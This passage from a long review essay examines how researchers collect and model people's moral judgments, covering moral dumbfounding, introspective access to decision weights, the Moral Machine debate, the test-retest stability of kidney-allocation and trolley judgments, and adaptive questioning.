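Royzman and colleagues then ran a similar interview with 28 other students. Of these, 21 disapproved, and none of the 19 who heard the counterargument changed their minds. Fifteen endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason but felt the act was wrong, so they looked dumbfounded. Yet all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. The interviewers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 students, who all agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons about harm. Most said they had felt pressure to do so, or had thought they were supposed to assume that no harm had occurred.

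In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues counted someone as having no reasons for disapproving only if they met two conditions. They had to accept that the siblings' act was harmless and believe that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Fourteen students met both conditions, and four of those had disapproved. When interviewed, one changed her verdict, one gave up the general belief about harm, and one said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The last kept his verdict and left the inconsistency unresolved, so one student in 53, or about 2%, counted as having no reasons.

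The low figure depends on counting any sincere reason as a supporting reason. Royzman and colleagues accept that people may infer harm because they already think an act is wrong. A student could then honestly cite harm even though thinking about harm had not led to the verdict. The studies' samples were small, and all came from undergraduate classes. But the second study shows that an interview can make people appear to have no reasons when they have several.

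Cushman and colleagues raise a separate objection. Haidt's students disapproved of sex between a brother and sister, and the rule "sex between a brother and sister is wrong" fits that verdict. A student who states the rule but cannot defend it has still stated everything needed to reach the verdict. Dumbfounding, if it exists, is therefore an inability to justify a rule. In the study of harm, many people could not identify the rule that their ratings followed, so that study is better evidence of tacit knowledge.

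The students' disbelief also matters when fitting a model to judgments of written cases. A dataset would describe Julie and Mark's case as harmless, because the text does, but most of the students expected harm when they judged it. A model fitted to their answers would attribute all their disapproval to incest, including the part that came from the harm they expected. The people Keswani and colleagues interviewed may have similarly filled the gaps in the kidney patients' descriptions.

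### How accurately people report their own weights

The doubt about people's explanations goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which reviewed a large body of experiments and proposed that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own studies, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices much as an observer would, by drawing on general ideas about what would plausibly cause such choices.

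Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, reached a much more favourable conclusion from five studies with 1,144 participants. In the main studies, each person made 100 choices, either between pairs of homes to rent or between pairs of films, described by nine features such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each feature. Morris and colleagues fitted a model to the choices and compared its weights with the reported ones. The correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. A correlation of 1 would mean that the reported weights rose and fell exactly in line with the fitted ones.

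About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, and they only had to name it to score close to 1. Leaving out everyone who used one feature lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

Accurate reports might still come from guesswork of the kind Nisbett and Wilson described. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed other participants all of one person's choices and paid them for accurate estimates of that person's weights. These observers were less accurate than the people who had made the choices, so the choosers knew something about their own weights that an outsider could not infer from the same choices. The choosers were also more accurate than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

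The studies also cast doubt on some of the older evidence. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone weighs up all the features and adds the results, but Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants did so. The others used shortcuts, such as looking only at the most important feature. If a researcher fits a weighted sum to the choices of someone who uses a shortcut, the fitted weights may be wrong, which would make an accurate report look mistaken. People's accounts of which features mattered also deserve more trust than their accounts of how they combined them, because the standardised slope relating reports to choices was between 0.52 and 0.74 for the weights but only 0.22 to 0.27 for the shortcuts.

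These results are compatible with the stocking experiment. Morris and colleagues asked about nine features shown on the screen, and people could report on those quite well. The shoppers did not know that position was a feature. Someone who can accurately rate the importance of age, health and dependents might still be influenced by which patient appears on the left.

None of the choices in Morris's study were moral, and the weaker result for films suggests that accuracy varies a good deal by subject. Keswani's interviewees struggled to put numbers on their moral weights, perhaps partly because producing a number unprompted in conversation is harder than placing nine features on a scale. These two studies don't show how well people would report their moral weights on such a scale.

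A student thesis by Farber (2026) found evidence of poorer self-knowledge. Farber had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that varied in nine features, then rank the features. Only 12.9% ranked first the feature that mattered most in their choices, close to the 11% expected from picking a feature at random. But 27 choices are not many for estimating how much each of nine features mattered to a person, so some of the mismatches probably come from errors in those estimates, not from poor self-knowledge. Morris and colleagues had almost four times as many choices from each person.

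### Guidance inferred from what experts do

If experts know more than they can tell, a description of their method based on what they do might be more useful than one based on what they say. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this in mathematics tutoring. An earlier team had interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to a child's mistake and condensed their answers into a three-step method. Cho and colleagues gave 320 tutoring conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of steps. Each conversation contained a novice's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake.

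They then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics. One group received the experts' stated method, another received the steps inferred from the conversations, and a third received no guidance. Two more groups received steps that GPT-4o had written under different conditions, in one case without seeing any conversations. Each participant replied to five mistakes by pupils, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far each group's average scores fell below those of the experts' own replies.

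| Guidance given to the novices | Gap to the experts (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without conversations | 0.482 |
| The experts' stated method | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o's steps, inferred from conversations | −0.088 |

The last two rows differ by 0.517 points, which is statistically significant. The steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing the conversations did no better than the experts' stated method, so the advantage came from the experts' behaviour, not from the model's general knowledge of teaching.

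Most of the gain was in tone. Novices who had the inferred steps scored 0.818 points higher for caring than those who had the experts' method, but the difference in usefulness was not significant. The overall score is the average of the two, so the difference in usefulness must have been about 0.2 points. The inferred steps began with acknowledging the pupil's effort and ended with encouragement. About 60% of the novices who received them opened with a phrase like "Good try", compared with about 40% of those whose steps GPT-4o wrote without access to the conversations.

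"Acknowledge the pupil's effort" is easy to put into words, and the experts had partly done so. Their method included encouraging and motivating the pupil, but listed these among ten possible strategies and ten possible intentions. Cho and colleagues take the result as support for Polanyi's view. A more cautious interpretation is that the experts underrated something they did routinely, and a list drawn from their behaviour gave it the prominence it deserved. Recovering this from behaviour is still useful, but an interviewer who had watched the experts at work might have recovered it too.

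The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because the same model inferred the steps and scored the results. Cho and colleagues checked the scoring by asking eight experienced human tutors to rate 40 replies. The tutors' ranking agreed well with GPT-4o's for caring (correlation 0.79) but only moderately for usefulness (0.54). The main pattern also held when a different company's model did the scoring. In a companion experiment where GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, general tips from college teaching websites produced overall scores about as high as the inferred steps did. The inferred steps did better on usefulness, and the general tips did as well or better on caring.

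If a hospital inferred guidance from its triage officers' past decisions in this way, the guidance would reflect their bad habits as readily as their good ones. The mistakes would probably take longer to show up than a mathematics tutor's.

### Adding words to choices

Researchers can also use words to correct a model built from choices. A model that reads descriptions of moral dilemmas needs some correction because it has far more features than a person could answer questions. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) used a text encoder, a program that turns each description of an action into a list of 4,096 numbers. A choice model with a separate weight for each number could fit twenty choices in countless ways. One set of weights might imply that the person values honesty, and another that they prefer short sentences.

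Wojtowicz and colleagues reduced the 4,096 weights to ten. They asked a language model for reasons to choose each action in many pairs of actions, then had it group the reasons into ten dimensions, such as "social harmony", "privacy" and "financial prudence". For each dimension, they found the combination of the 4,096 numbers that best matched it. The reduced model could use only these ten combinations, so it ignored every other difference between the descriptions.

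In the experiment, 450 people each made twenty choices between actions in everyday dilemmas, answering "Which action is more ethical or understandable?" For the group that only made choices, the ten named dimensions raised held-out accuracy by 8.1 percentage points over ten random combinations of the same numbers. Random combinations are a weak baseline, but the named dimensions also did better than the ten combinations along which the descriptions varied most.

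This result suggests that people could state reasons that account for much of the pattern in their moral choices, which limits how much of the knowledge behind those choices must be tacit. But the dimensions' names need careful reading. One dimension is "moral integrity", which the language model defined as acting in line with personal ethics, honesty and moral consistency. We would expect such a dimension to help predict which action people call ethical, but we learn little from it about what they think ethics requires.

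The other two groups also corrected the model. After each choice, they saw three statements that the model had inferred, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One group could confirm or remove each statement, which raised held-out accuracy by a further 4.5 points over the model that used only the ten dimensions and choices. The other could re-grade each statement on a five-level scale from "downplay" to "prioritize", which added 2.3 points.

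So people's words contained information about their judgments that twenty choices did not reveal. The benefit was greatest after the first few choices and shrank as people made more, as one would expect if the words mainly made up for a shortage of data. The size of the benefit also depends on how much weight the model gives the words. Wojtowicz and colleagues obtained the gains of 4.5 and 2.3 points by setting that weight after the experiment and testing it on participants whose data they had not used to set it. With the weight they had used during the sessions, the gains were only 1.8 and 1.1 points, and the second was not statistically significant.

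The cruder form of correction helped more, possibly because people know which considerations matter to them better than they know how much each one matters, as Keswani's interviews suggest. But in a parallel study of film choices, the finer form helped more, so this explanation may be wrong or may apply only to moral cases.

### Endorsement as a test of a model

After participants made their choices, Wojtowicz and colleagues showed each person in the correcting groups two summaries of their preferences, one from the model that used their corrections and one from the model that did not. People preferred the summary from the model that used their corrections in both the moral and the film studies. The film study shows why we can't conclude from this that the model captured their preferences better.

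Among the 151 people who confirmed or removed statements about their taste in films, the corrections did not improve held-out accuracy. The estimated change was −0.7 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and +0.1 at the settings used during the sessions. These people still preferred the corrected summary. Their average preference was 1.07, compared with 0.47 on the same scale for the corresponding group in the moral study, where corrections had improved accuracy. A likely reason is that they had just approved or removed the statements the model used to build the summary, so it repeated their own opinion of themselves.

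People's agreement with an interpretation of a model is therefore weak evidence that it is correct. If a hospital showed triage officers a summary of the weights learned from their decisions and they all agreed with it, they might agree because the summary is accurate or because it describes the officers they would like to be. Rejection is also ambiguous, since the people who disowned the contact principle did so even though it accurately described their own ratings.

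The same caution applies to *WeBuildAI* (Lee and colleagues, 2019), a study with a Pittsburgh charity that delivers surplus food to organisations serving people in need. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff compared pairs of organisations that might receive a delivery, and the researchers fitted a model to each person's choices. Participants also wrote their own scoring rules for factors such as travel time and local poverty. When they saw both models side by side and were asked which represented them better, most chose the learned model.

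We would expect this result if people judge with more than they can state, because their own rules would leave out something the learned model had picked up. But people might also prefer the learned model because writing rules is difficult and they had little confidence in their attempt. To find out which model came closer to their judgment, we would have to test which better predicted new choices. Their preference is weak evidence of accuracy, but it is more useful as evidence of whether people will accept an algorithm that acts on their behalf, which a charity that depends on volunteers has good reason to care about.

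### What words and choices each miss

Suppose a triage officer says prognosis matters three times as much as age, but a model fitted to the officer's past decisions gives the two equal weight. The equal weights may reflect a tacit judgment, but there are several other possible explanations, and each needs a different check.

The fitted weights may be wrong. If older patients in the records usually had the worse prognosis, many pairs of weights for age and prognosis would fit the decisions almost equally well. The officer's statement might then be more accurate than the fitted weights. New cases in which the older patient has the better prognosis would show which is right.

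The officer may also have known something that the records omit. Two patients may have the same recorded prognosis even though the officer could see that the older one was much frailer, just as the students saw harm in events that were described as harmless. We can't tell from choices what a person believed the facts to be, so somebody has to ask the officer, who can probably answer.

Another possibility is that age influenced the officer as much as prognosis did, without the officer noticing. What people say is least reliable in this case, because they cannot report an influence they are unaware of and may sincerely deny it. Matched pairs of cases can reveal such an influence, as they did for the intention principle, but only if a researcher suspects it and varies it. The researcher then needs to show the officer the result. The officer has put a piece of tacit knowledge into words if they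 recognize the influence and think it was right, but has discovered a bias if the result embarrasses them.

Comparing predictions can show whether the gap is large enough to investigate. The researcher turns the officer's statement into a model, with weights in a three-to-one ratio, and tests it on the same held-out decisions as the fitted model. If the stated weights predicted 79% and the fitted weights 80%, the statement would cover nearly everything the fitted model learned. If the figures were 65% and 80%, the decisions would contain a good deal that the statement left out. Unlike the articulability gap that Spangher and colleagues measured, this difference depends on what one person happened to say. The officer should therefore have a fair chance to revise the statement before anyone calls the difference tacit knowledge, since the students in the dumbfounding interviews had plenty to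 say once somebody asked them the right question.

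## Collecting judgments and checking that they are stable

If a triage officer's stated weights disagree with the officer's choices, it matters how a researcher obtained those choices. Elicitation is the procedure researchers use to collect judgments from people, such as a survey of paired choices. Its designer decides which cases to present, how to describe them, which answers to allow and how often to ask each question. Changing any of these decisions can produce different weights from the same people.

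### Which cases to present

A modeller learns very little from easy cases. In one pair from the second kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, both patients would gain ten years of life and neither had elderly dependents. Patient A had waited one year and was morbidly obese. Patient B had waited seven years, was of normal weight, and could work ten more hours a week than A after the transplant. People chose B 99.5% of the time. Any model that counts those three features in the expected direction will predict B, however it weighs them, so even thousands of answers to this pair would not show whether waiting time matters more to people than obesity.

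A survey made up entirely of dilemmas has the opposite fault. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, describe dilemmas as "knife-edge cases" that philosophers use to expose possible shortcomings of ethical theories. They object to grading machines by how well their answers match people's, because a dilemma is designed to have no right answer. Dilemmas are also limited for someone who only wants to predict judgments, because they cover a narrow part of moral life. The Moral Machine, for example, always offers two outcomes and states who will die, so it can't show how people weigh a small risk to many against a large risk to one.

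The mix of easy and hard cases also affects a model's measured accuracy. Suppose a model predicts 99% of the answers to easy cases and 60% of the answers to hard ones. It will score about 95% on a test where 90% of the cases are easy, but about 80% on a test where half are easy. A held-out accuracy therefore means little unless the reader knows what share of the test cases were hard.

### How to describe them

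Boerstler and colleagues randomised which patient appeared on the left of the screen and which on the right, and shuffled the order of the features. This prevents a preference for one side, like that of the shoppers who favoured the stockings on the right, from distorting the weights for age or dependents. But the preference remains, and on a close call it could lead someone to choose one patient on Monday and the other on Tuesday. The records would show only that the answer had changed.

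Wording is harder to randomise. Most research on it gives one description to one group of people and another description to a second group. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that such comparisons cannot accurately show how far wording affects moral judgments, and they tested four types of wording effect on the same people instead. For example, suppose 60% of one group approve of an act under the first description and 50% of the other group approve under the second. Perhaps only 10% of people would change their answer with the wording. But the figures would be the same if 90% would change their answer, with 50% switching from approval to disapproval and 40% switching the other way.

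### Which answers to allow

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that the car should ignore whether the victims were men or women. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered with 2,352 people from Britain and the United States. They asked how self-driving cars should behave, with a separate question for each factor. Half the participants, selected at random, had two options, such as killing men to save women or the reverse. The other half could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

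Of the people who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved women. A choice model fitted to these answers would give women a score advantage of about 2.0, since 1/(1 + exp(−2.0)) is 88%. But when a comparable group could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did, so almost nobody in that group wanted the car to consider gender. A forced-choice survey can measure how many people lean one way, but a large majority may do so only because the survey requires them to choose.

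The Moral Machine's creators objected in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) that the first two options mention killing, while the third sounds entirely pleasant. They pointed out that the third could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second study, with 843 Americans, their third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who were obeying the law. Awad and colleagues noted that support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study on half of the questions.

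Awad and colleagues also argued that visitors who wanted a car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves. Each dilemma varied at least two factors, so they could usually decide by another factor. If millions had done this, age would have had hardly any weight in the results.

Their main evidence came from sliders that the website offered after the thirteen dilemmas. Visitors could set how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the slider settings confirmed strong preferences for saving humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally. For gender, fitness, staying on course, and pedestrians against passengers, the most common setting was equal treatment, and the dilemmas had also shown only weak preferences. The two measures clearly conflicted only on social status, where people favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas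 but set the slider to equal treatment.

However, the website started each slider at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the answers just given, rather than at the midpoint. More than 99% of these users moved at least one slider, but for one of the nine factors, only about a third moved the slider. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only the sliders that people had moved, though even those people had seen the website's estimate first.

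The two teams' evidence agrees on gender and status, and a weight learned for either from forced choices should not be taken as something people want a car to act on. Age remains in dispute, because about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted children and elderly people treated equally, while the slider responses clearly favoured the young.

Formats that seem neutral can also produce conflicting judgments. *Moral Preference Reversals* reports six studies, with 719 participants in total, that compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they judged each act separately, but the order reversed when they saw the two together. They also favoured the direct killing more often in a matching task, in which people usually supply a number that would make two options equally good, than when they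 chose or gave ratings. A model fitted to ratings of single acts could therefore rank these two acts in the opposite order from a model fitted to comparisons, even if neither model contained an error.

### Hypothetical and real choices

When a survey participant gives the kidney to patient B, no real patient is affected. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) tested how much this matters by having people face a trolley problem in person. Each student saw two cages in a laboratory, one holding five mice and the other holding one, both wired to an electroshock machine. The experimenter explained that in twenty seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

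Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did not press the button that would have spared the five mice. Another 83 students read about the same situation, and 34% of them said they would not press it. All the students had rated ten hypothetical dilemmas about sacrificing one to save several. Students who found such sacrifices more acceptable were more likely to say they would press the button in the written version. In the real version, the ratings did not significantly predict what students did, but those who found sacrifice more acceptable felt less doubt and discomfort about their decision.

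The difference between 16% and 34% is reasonable evidence that written answers can give a wrong estimate of how a group will act. The evidence that hypothetical answers do not predict an individual's behaviour is weaker. A one-point rise in the acceptability rating multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14 in the written version and by 1.35 in the real one, but both figures are uncertain enough that the gap could easily be due to chance. Timing could also explain part of the gap. The real-life group had rated the dilemmas one to two weeks earlier, while the other group went straight from the ratings to the written mouse scenario, and people's answers to such dilemmas shift within a week even when both sets of answers are written.

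On average, the students were 55% sure that no shock would follow, though only 12 said they were certain, and most felt very uncomfortable. The victims were mice, which may matter more than Bostyn and colleagues allow. But Colman, Gold and Pulford point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that other researchers had already compared real and hypothetical trolley problems in 2014 and 2015, so the case does not rest only on the experiment with mice.

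### Asking the same question again

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to judge six trolley-style dilemmas, then judge them again six to eight days later. They changed the characters' names to make people less likely to remember the stories. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it".

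The ratings from the two weeks had a correlation of 0.66. On average, 49% of people changed their rating, and 14% crossed the midpoint and so recommended the opposite action. These reversals were large, averaging 3.56 points. They were least common (8%) in the dilemma about a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five, and most common (20%) in the one about someone who could divert poisonous gas from five workers to one. Just under half of the participants never reversed a judgment. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that psychologists sometimes use a single dilemma to classify a person as a utilitarian, someone who judges acts by their total consequences, but about one person in seven would be classified differently a week later.

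Asking someone the same question twice can show that their answer changed, but not which answer they usually give. Boerstler and colleagues repeated six of their kidney choices, three designed to be easy and three to be controversial, in up to ten sessions. They showed each choice once per session in the first study and twice in the second. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, and analysed the 19 and 52, respectively, who gave at least half of the 600 answers requested.

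They measured response stability, which is how often a person gives their own most frequent answer when the same case is repeated. Someone who chooses patient A eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%. The lowest possible score is 50%, but someone who tossed a coin every time would usually score higher, because one side tends to come up more often by luck. They would average about 62% over ten answers and 59% over twenty.

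The results of the second study were as follows.

| Repeated pair | Choices for the more popular patient | Average response stability | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 5 |
| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% | 5 |
| Easy 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 6 |
| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 7 |
| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% | 7 |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% | 6 |

In the second controversial pair, patient A would gain ten years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years and was underweight. Patient B would gain twenty years and could work twice as many hours, but had no dependents, had waited only three years and was obese. Participants split almost evenly between the two patients, but each participant usually chose the same patient each time, so they disagreed with each other more than with their own earlier answers.

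Stability varied widely between people, which the averages don't show. On each controversial pair, between 15 and 23 people always chose the same patient, while three or four split their answers almost evenly. Only 5 of the 52 were perfectly stable on all six pairs. People were more consistent in the first study, with stability of 90 to 95% on the three supposedly controversial pairs. But two of those pairs turned out not to be controversial, since 92% of choices went the same way.

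Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. In the second study, people had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Answers that departed from a person's usual choice also took longer. On the second controversial pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual answer. The number of features to compare does not explain the changes either, because the patients in the first easy pair differed on all five features and people still gave their usual answer 99% of the time.

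Stability had more to do with how close the two patients' scores were for the person choosing, which Boerstler and colleagues calculated by fitting a choice model to each person's answers. On the controversial pairs, answers were more stable when the scores were further apart (correlation 0.43). This test is partly circular, because the repeated pairs were among the answers used to fit the weights. If someone wavered over a pair, the fitting procedure would tend to give the two patients similar scores. But the repeated controversial pairs made up only a tenth of the questions, and the longer response times also suggest that people found these choices hard.

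All of these participants were volunteers with no stake in the outcome, and most lived in the United States. More than a third of the recruits gave too few answers to be included, and those who stayed may have been more careful than those who left. Transplant doctors' judgments might be more stable because they have policies to apply, or less stable because they notice more about each patient.

### The accuracy ceiling

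The accuracy ceiling is the highest accuracy any model could reach, given that people disagree and change their answers. If someone gives their usual answer to a case 86% of the time, the ceiling for that person and case is 86%, unless the model also learns what makes the answer change.

Researchers who ask each question twice see a different number. If the two answers are independent, they agree when both are usual or both are unusual:

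P(agree) = 0.86² + 0.14² = 0.740 + 0.020 ≈ 0.76

People would therefore agree with themselves only 76% of the time, although a model could predict their answers with up to 86% accuracy. A model scoring 80% would exceed the agreement rate but still be below the ceiling. When the agreement rate *a* is known for one person and one case, the ceiling is (1 + √(2a − 1))/2, which gives 0.86 when *a* is 0.76.

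The two studies of stability both report a figure of about 14%, but the figures measure different things. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared two single answers and found that 14% of judgments reversed. Boerstler's participants departed from their usual answer about 14% of the time on the controversial pairs. By the same arithmetic as before, if two answers conflict 14% of the time, each departs from the usual answer only about 8% of the time. This suggests that the controversial kidney choices were less stable than the trolley judgments. The conversion is rough because it ignores people who moved to or from the midpoint of the scale and treats everyone as equally unstable.

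The formula also assumes that people answer afresh each time. If someone remembers last week's answer and repeats it to be consistent, the agreement rate will rise and the calculated ceiling will be too high.

The ceiling also depends on whether the model has information about who is answering. A model that receives only the two patients' features must make the same prediction for everyone, so it can score at most 52.9% on the second controversial pair. A model that also receives each person's usual answer could reach about 86%. A score of 53% on this pair would therefore be poor only for a model that had those usual answers.

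### Why answers change

Suppose a triage officer judges the same pair of patients on ten days and chooses A six times. Tiredness or distraction may have added noise to the answers. The officer may consider the patients equally deserving and pick one arbitrarily. The officer may also have still been learning what to look for during the first few days, or may have changed their mind for a reason. The stability score is 60% in every case, because it depends only on how many times each patient was chosen, not on the order of the choices. AAAAAABBBB, which has a single lasting switch, gets the same score as ABAABABABA, which has eight switches.

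| Explanation | What repeated answers would show | How to use the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Scattered changes, even on the same day | Take the usual answer |
| A real tie | Scattered changes that stop when one patient's case improves slightly | Record a tie |
| Learning | Many changes at first, then few | Give less weight to early answers |
| A changed mind | One lasting switch, with a reason | Take the latest answer |

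Noise and ties are the hardest to tell apart, since both change answers mostly on close calls. One test is to improve patient A slightly, such as by adding a year of expected life. If the officer had thought the patients exactly equal, the officer should now choose A every time. If the officer still wavers, either the noise is large enough to hide the effect of the extra year or the officer cannot compare the patients precisely. A simpler method is to offer "no preference" as an answer, although people may then use it to avoid a painful choice.

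Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who is indifferent can decide in a perfectly stable way and still give different answers, which is a kind of consistency the stability score doesn't measure. But they add that the patients are not indifferent to who gets the kidney, so a system trained on these answers would need to recognise a tie instead of treating whichever patient came out slightly ahead as preferred.

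Asking about the same pair twice in one session helps tell the other explanations apart. Noise should produce about as many conflicting answers within a session as between sessions. If the officer's mood varies from day to day, or the officer has changed their mind, answers from the same session should agree more often than answers from different sessions. Boerstler's second study used this design, as did *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a kidney study that repeated six pairs twice per session.

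The best evidence on changed minds comes from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, who brought back 241 of their participants for a third round. Those who had changed their answers between the first two rounds were more likely to change again, whereas answers changed for good reasons should have lasted. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them. They made about 17% of the rating changes between the first two rounds, so they changed their ratings hardly more often than everyone else. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking did not change more either.

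There are slight signs of learning. The correlation between successive rounds rose from 0.66 to 0.74, and reversals fell from 14% to 12%. People might have been settling on a view, or they might have been beginning to remember their answers.

These findings make it unlikely that deliberate changes of mind explain most of the instability in answers to trolley problems, at least within a few weeks. They do not show whether the rest is noise or indecision, and they may not apply to people who decide real cases for a living, who have more occasion to learn from them. The uncertainty matters most for tacit knowledge, because the most informative answers are also likely to be the least stable. An officer needs judgment beyond the written policy mainly when the policy does not settle the case, and those cases will often be close calls.

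### Letting earlier answers choose the next question

People tire of surveys, so researchers try to learn as much as possible from each question. In adaptive questioning, which computer scientists call active learning, a program uses the answers so far to choose the next pair. Suppose researchers want to find out how many extra years of life a person thinks one dependent is worth, and they know only that the answer is between 0 and 20. The first question pairs a patient who has one dependent with a patient who would live 10 years longer. If the person prefers the patient with the dependent, the value must be above 10, and the next question uses 15 years. Each answer halves the range, and five answers narrow it to less than a year.

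The program is vulnerable to mistakes because it deliberately looks for close calls. Suppose the person's true value is 12 years. The first question is fairly close, so the person might mistakenly choose the patient with 10 extra years. The program concludes that the value is below 10 and asks about 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. Even if every later answer is correct, the estimate will approach 10 and never reach 12. Less rigid programs avoid this by treating each answer as evidence, not proof, but they still use earlier answers to choose later questions.

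Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, compared two adaptive methods with choosing pairs at random. They used simulated people, whose true weights they knew. One adaptive method selected the pair closest to the current model's dividing line between A and B. The other, a Bayesian method, tracked uncertainty about the person's preferences and selected the question expected to be most informative. Each simulated person answered up to 50 questions.

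While preferences stayed fixed, both adaptive methods beat random questions. The team then changed the simulated person's weights partway through the survey. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered, and it overtook random questioning within about 20 questions even when the new weights were unrelated to the old ones. With ten features and a change after question 20 or 30, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse. Their early questions had focused on finding the exact boundary of preferences the person no longer held, while the random questions had covered all kinds of cases.

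The source of the noise also mattered. When the weights were fixed and random error affected each comparison of the scores, so that answers to close calls flipped most often, the Bayesian method still learned faster than random questioning, even with a lot of error. When the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, adaptive questioning had almost no advantage. The advantage also shrank when the simulated people used if-then rules that the model could not represent, or relied on features that the survey left out.

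Real kidney choices may involve both kinds of noise. Boerstler's participants wavered most on close calls, which the Bayesian method can handle, but models fitted to different sessions of the same person also disagreed more than we would expect if that person followed a fixed rule. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving less weight to older answers or discarding the first few, but note that these remedies require knowing in advance how people's answers are likely to change. A researcher could find out with a pilot survey that repeats some questions over several days. The repeats would take up some of the time that adaptive questioning is meant to save, but without them nobody could tell whether the program was learning a person's values or fitting a few answers that the person would not give on another day.

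## Choosing the features and the form of the model

Researchers choose which features the model receives and how it can combine them. If they leave out a feature, or choose a form that cannot represent a rule, better questions and more answers cannot make up for it.

Suppose a triage officer ignores age up to 80 but gives patients over 80 much lower priority. A model with a single weight for age applies the same penalty to each year of age, so it will show a mild bias against 50-year-olds that the officer does not have. Splitting age into bands would solve the problem, but the modeler has to think of it. Trying every possibility is rarely practical, since even a simple description of the Moral Machine's dilemmas allows more than 11,000 three-way combinations of features.

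### Using a neural network to find what is missing

That count comes from *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), which proposes a more systematic way to find missing features. The paper tries this method on 15.2 million Moral Machine choices in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

They began with three choice models that a person can read. The first gave each of the twenty characters a weight and added up the weights on each side. The second ignored who the characters were and applied two duties, with one penalty for saving a group if the car had to swerve to do it and another if the group was crossing illegally. The third combined the first two and had 22 weights.

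They then trained a neural network on the same descriptions of the dilemmas, with more than 3,000 adjustable numbers and the ability to combine the inputs in almost any way. In a preliminary version of the work, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), the choice models predicted better on small samples, and the network overtook them only with more than about 100,000 choices. Because the network had no extra information, its lead meant that people's choices contained patterns that the choice models could not represent.

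The researchers found these regularities by listing the dilemmas where the network and the readable model disagreed most and looking for something those dilemmas had in common. They turned the shared property into a new feature, refitted the readable model, and repeated the process until the two models predicted about equally well.

One such dilemma in the preliminary version has a pregnant woman crossing illegally in the car's path and a cat crossing legally in the other lane. About 78% of people saved the woman. The network predicted 80%, but the readable model predicted only 41%. It had learned one penalty for crossing illegally and another for swerving, and together they outweighed the difference in value it had learned between a woman and a cat. The researchers therefore added a feature that marks any dilemma with humans on one side and animals on the other. They added a feature for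 old against young because of another cluster of disagreements.

Both features were among six contrasts that the Moral Machine's designers had built into the dilemmas without telling visitors. The network had learned them from the characters alone. Supplying all six as extra inputs improved the network on small samples but not on large ones.

### Why the largest errors mislead

The usual way to improve a model is to compare it directly with the data and study its largest errors. The largest error here is on a dilemma in which the car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats in the other lane. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 people let the humans die. The readable model predicted 11.5%, and the network predicted 16.8%.

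Agrawal and colleagues found 44 other dilemmas with almost the same structure, in which people chose between saving equal numbers of similar humans and pets, with no crossing signal. In those dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of people let the humans die. A researcher who tried to correct the model's largest error would have been looking for a moral reason to prefer one particular set of pets.

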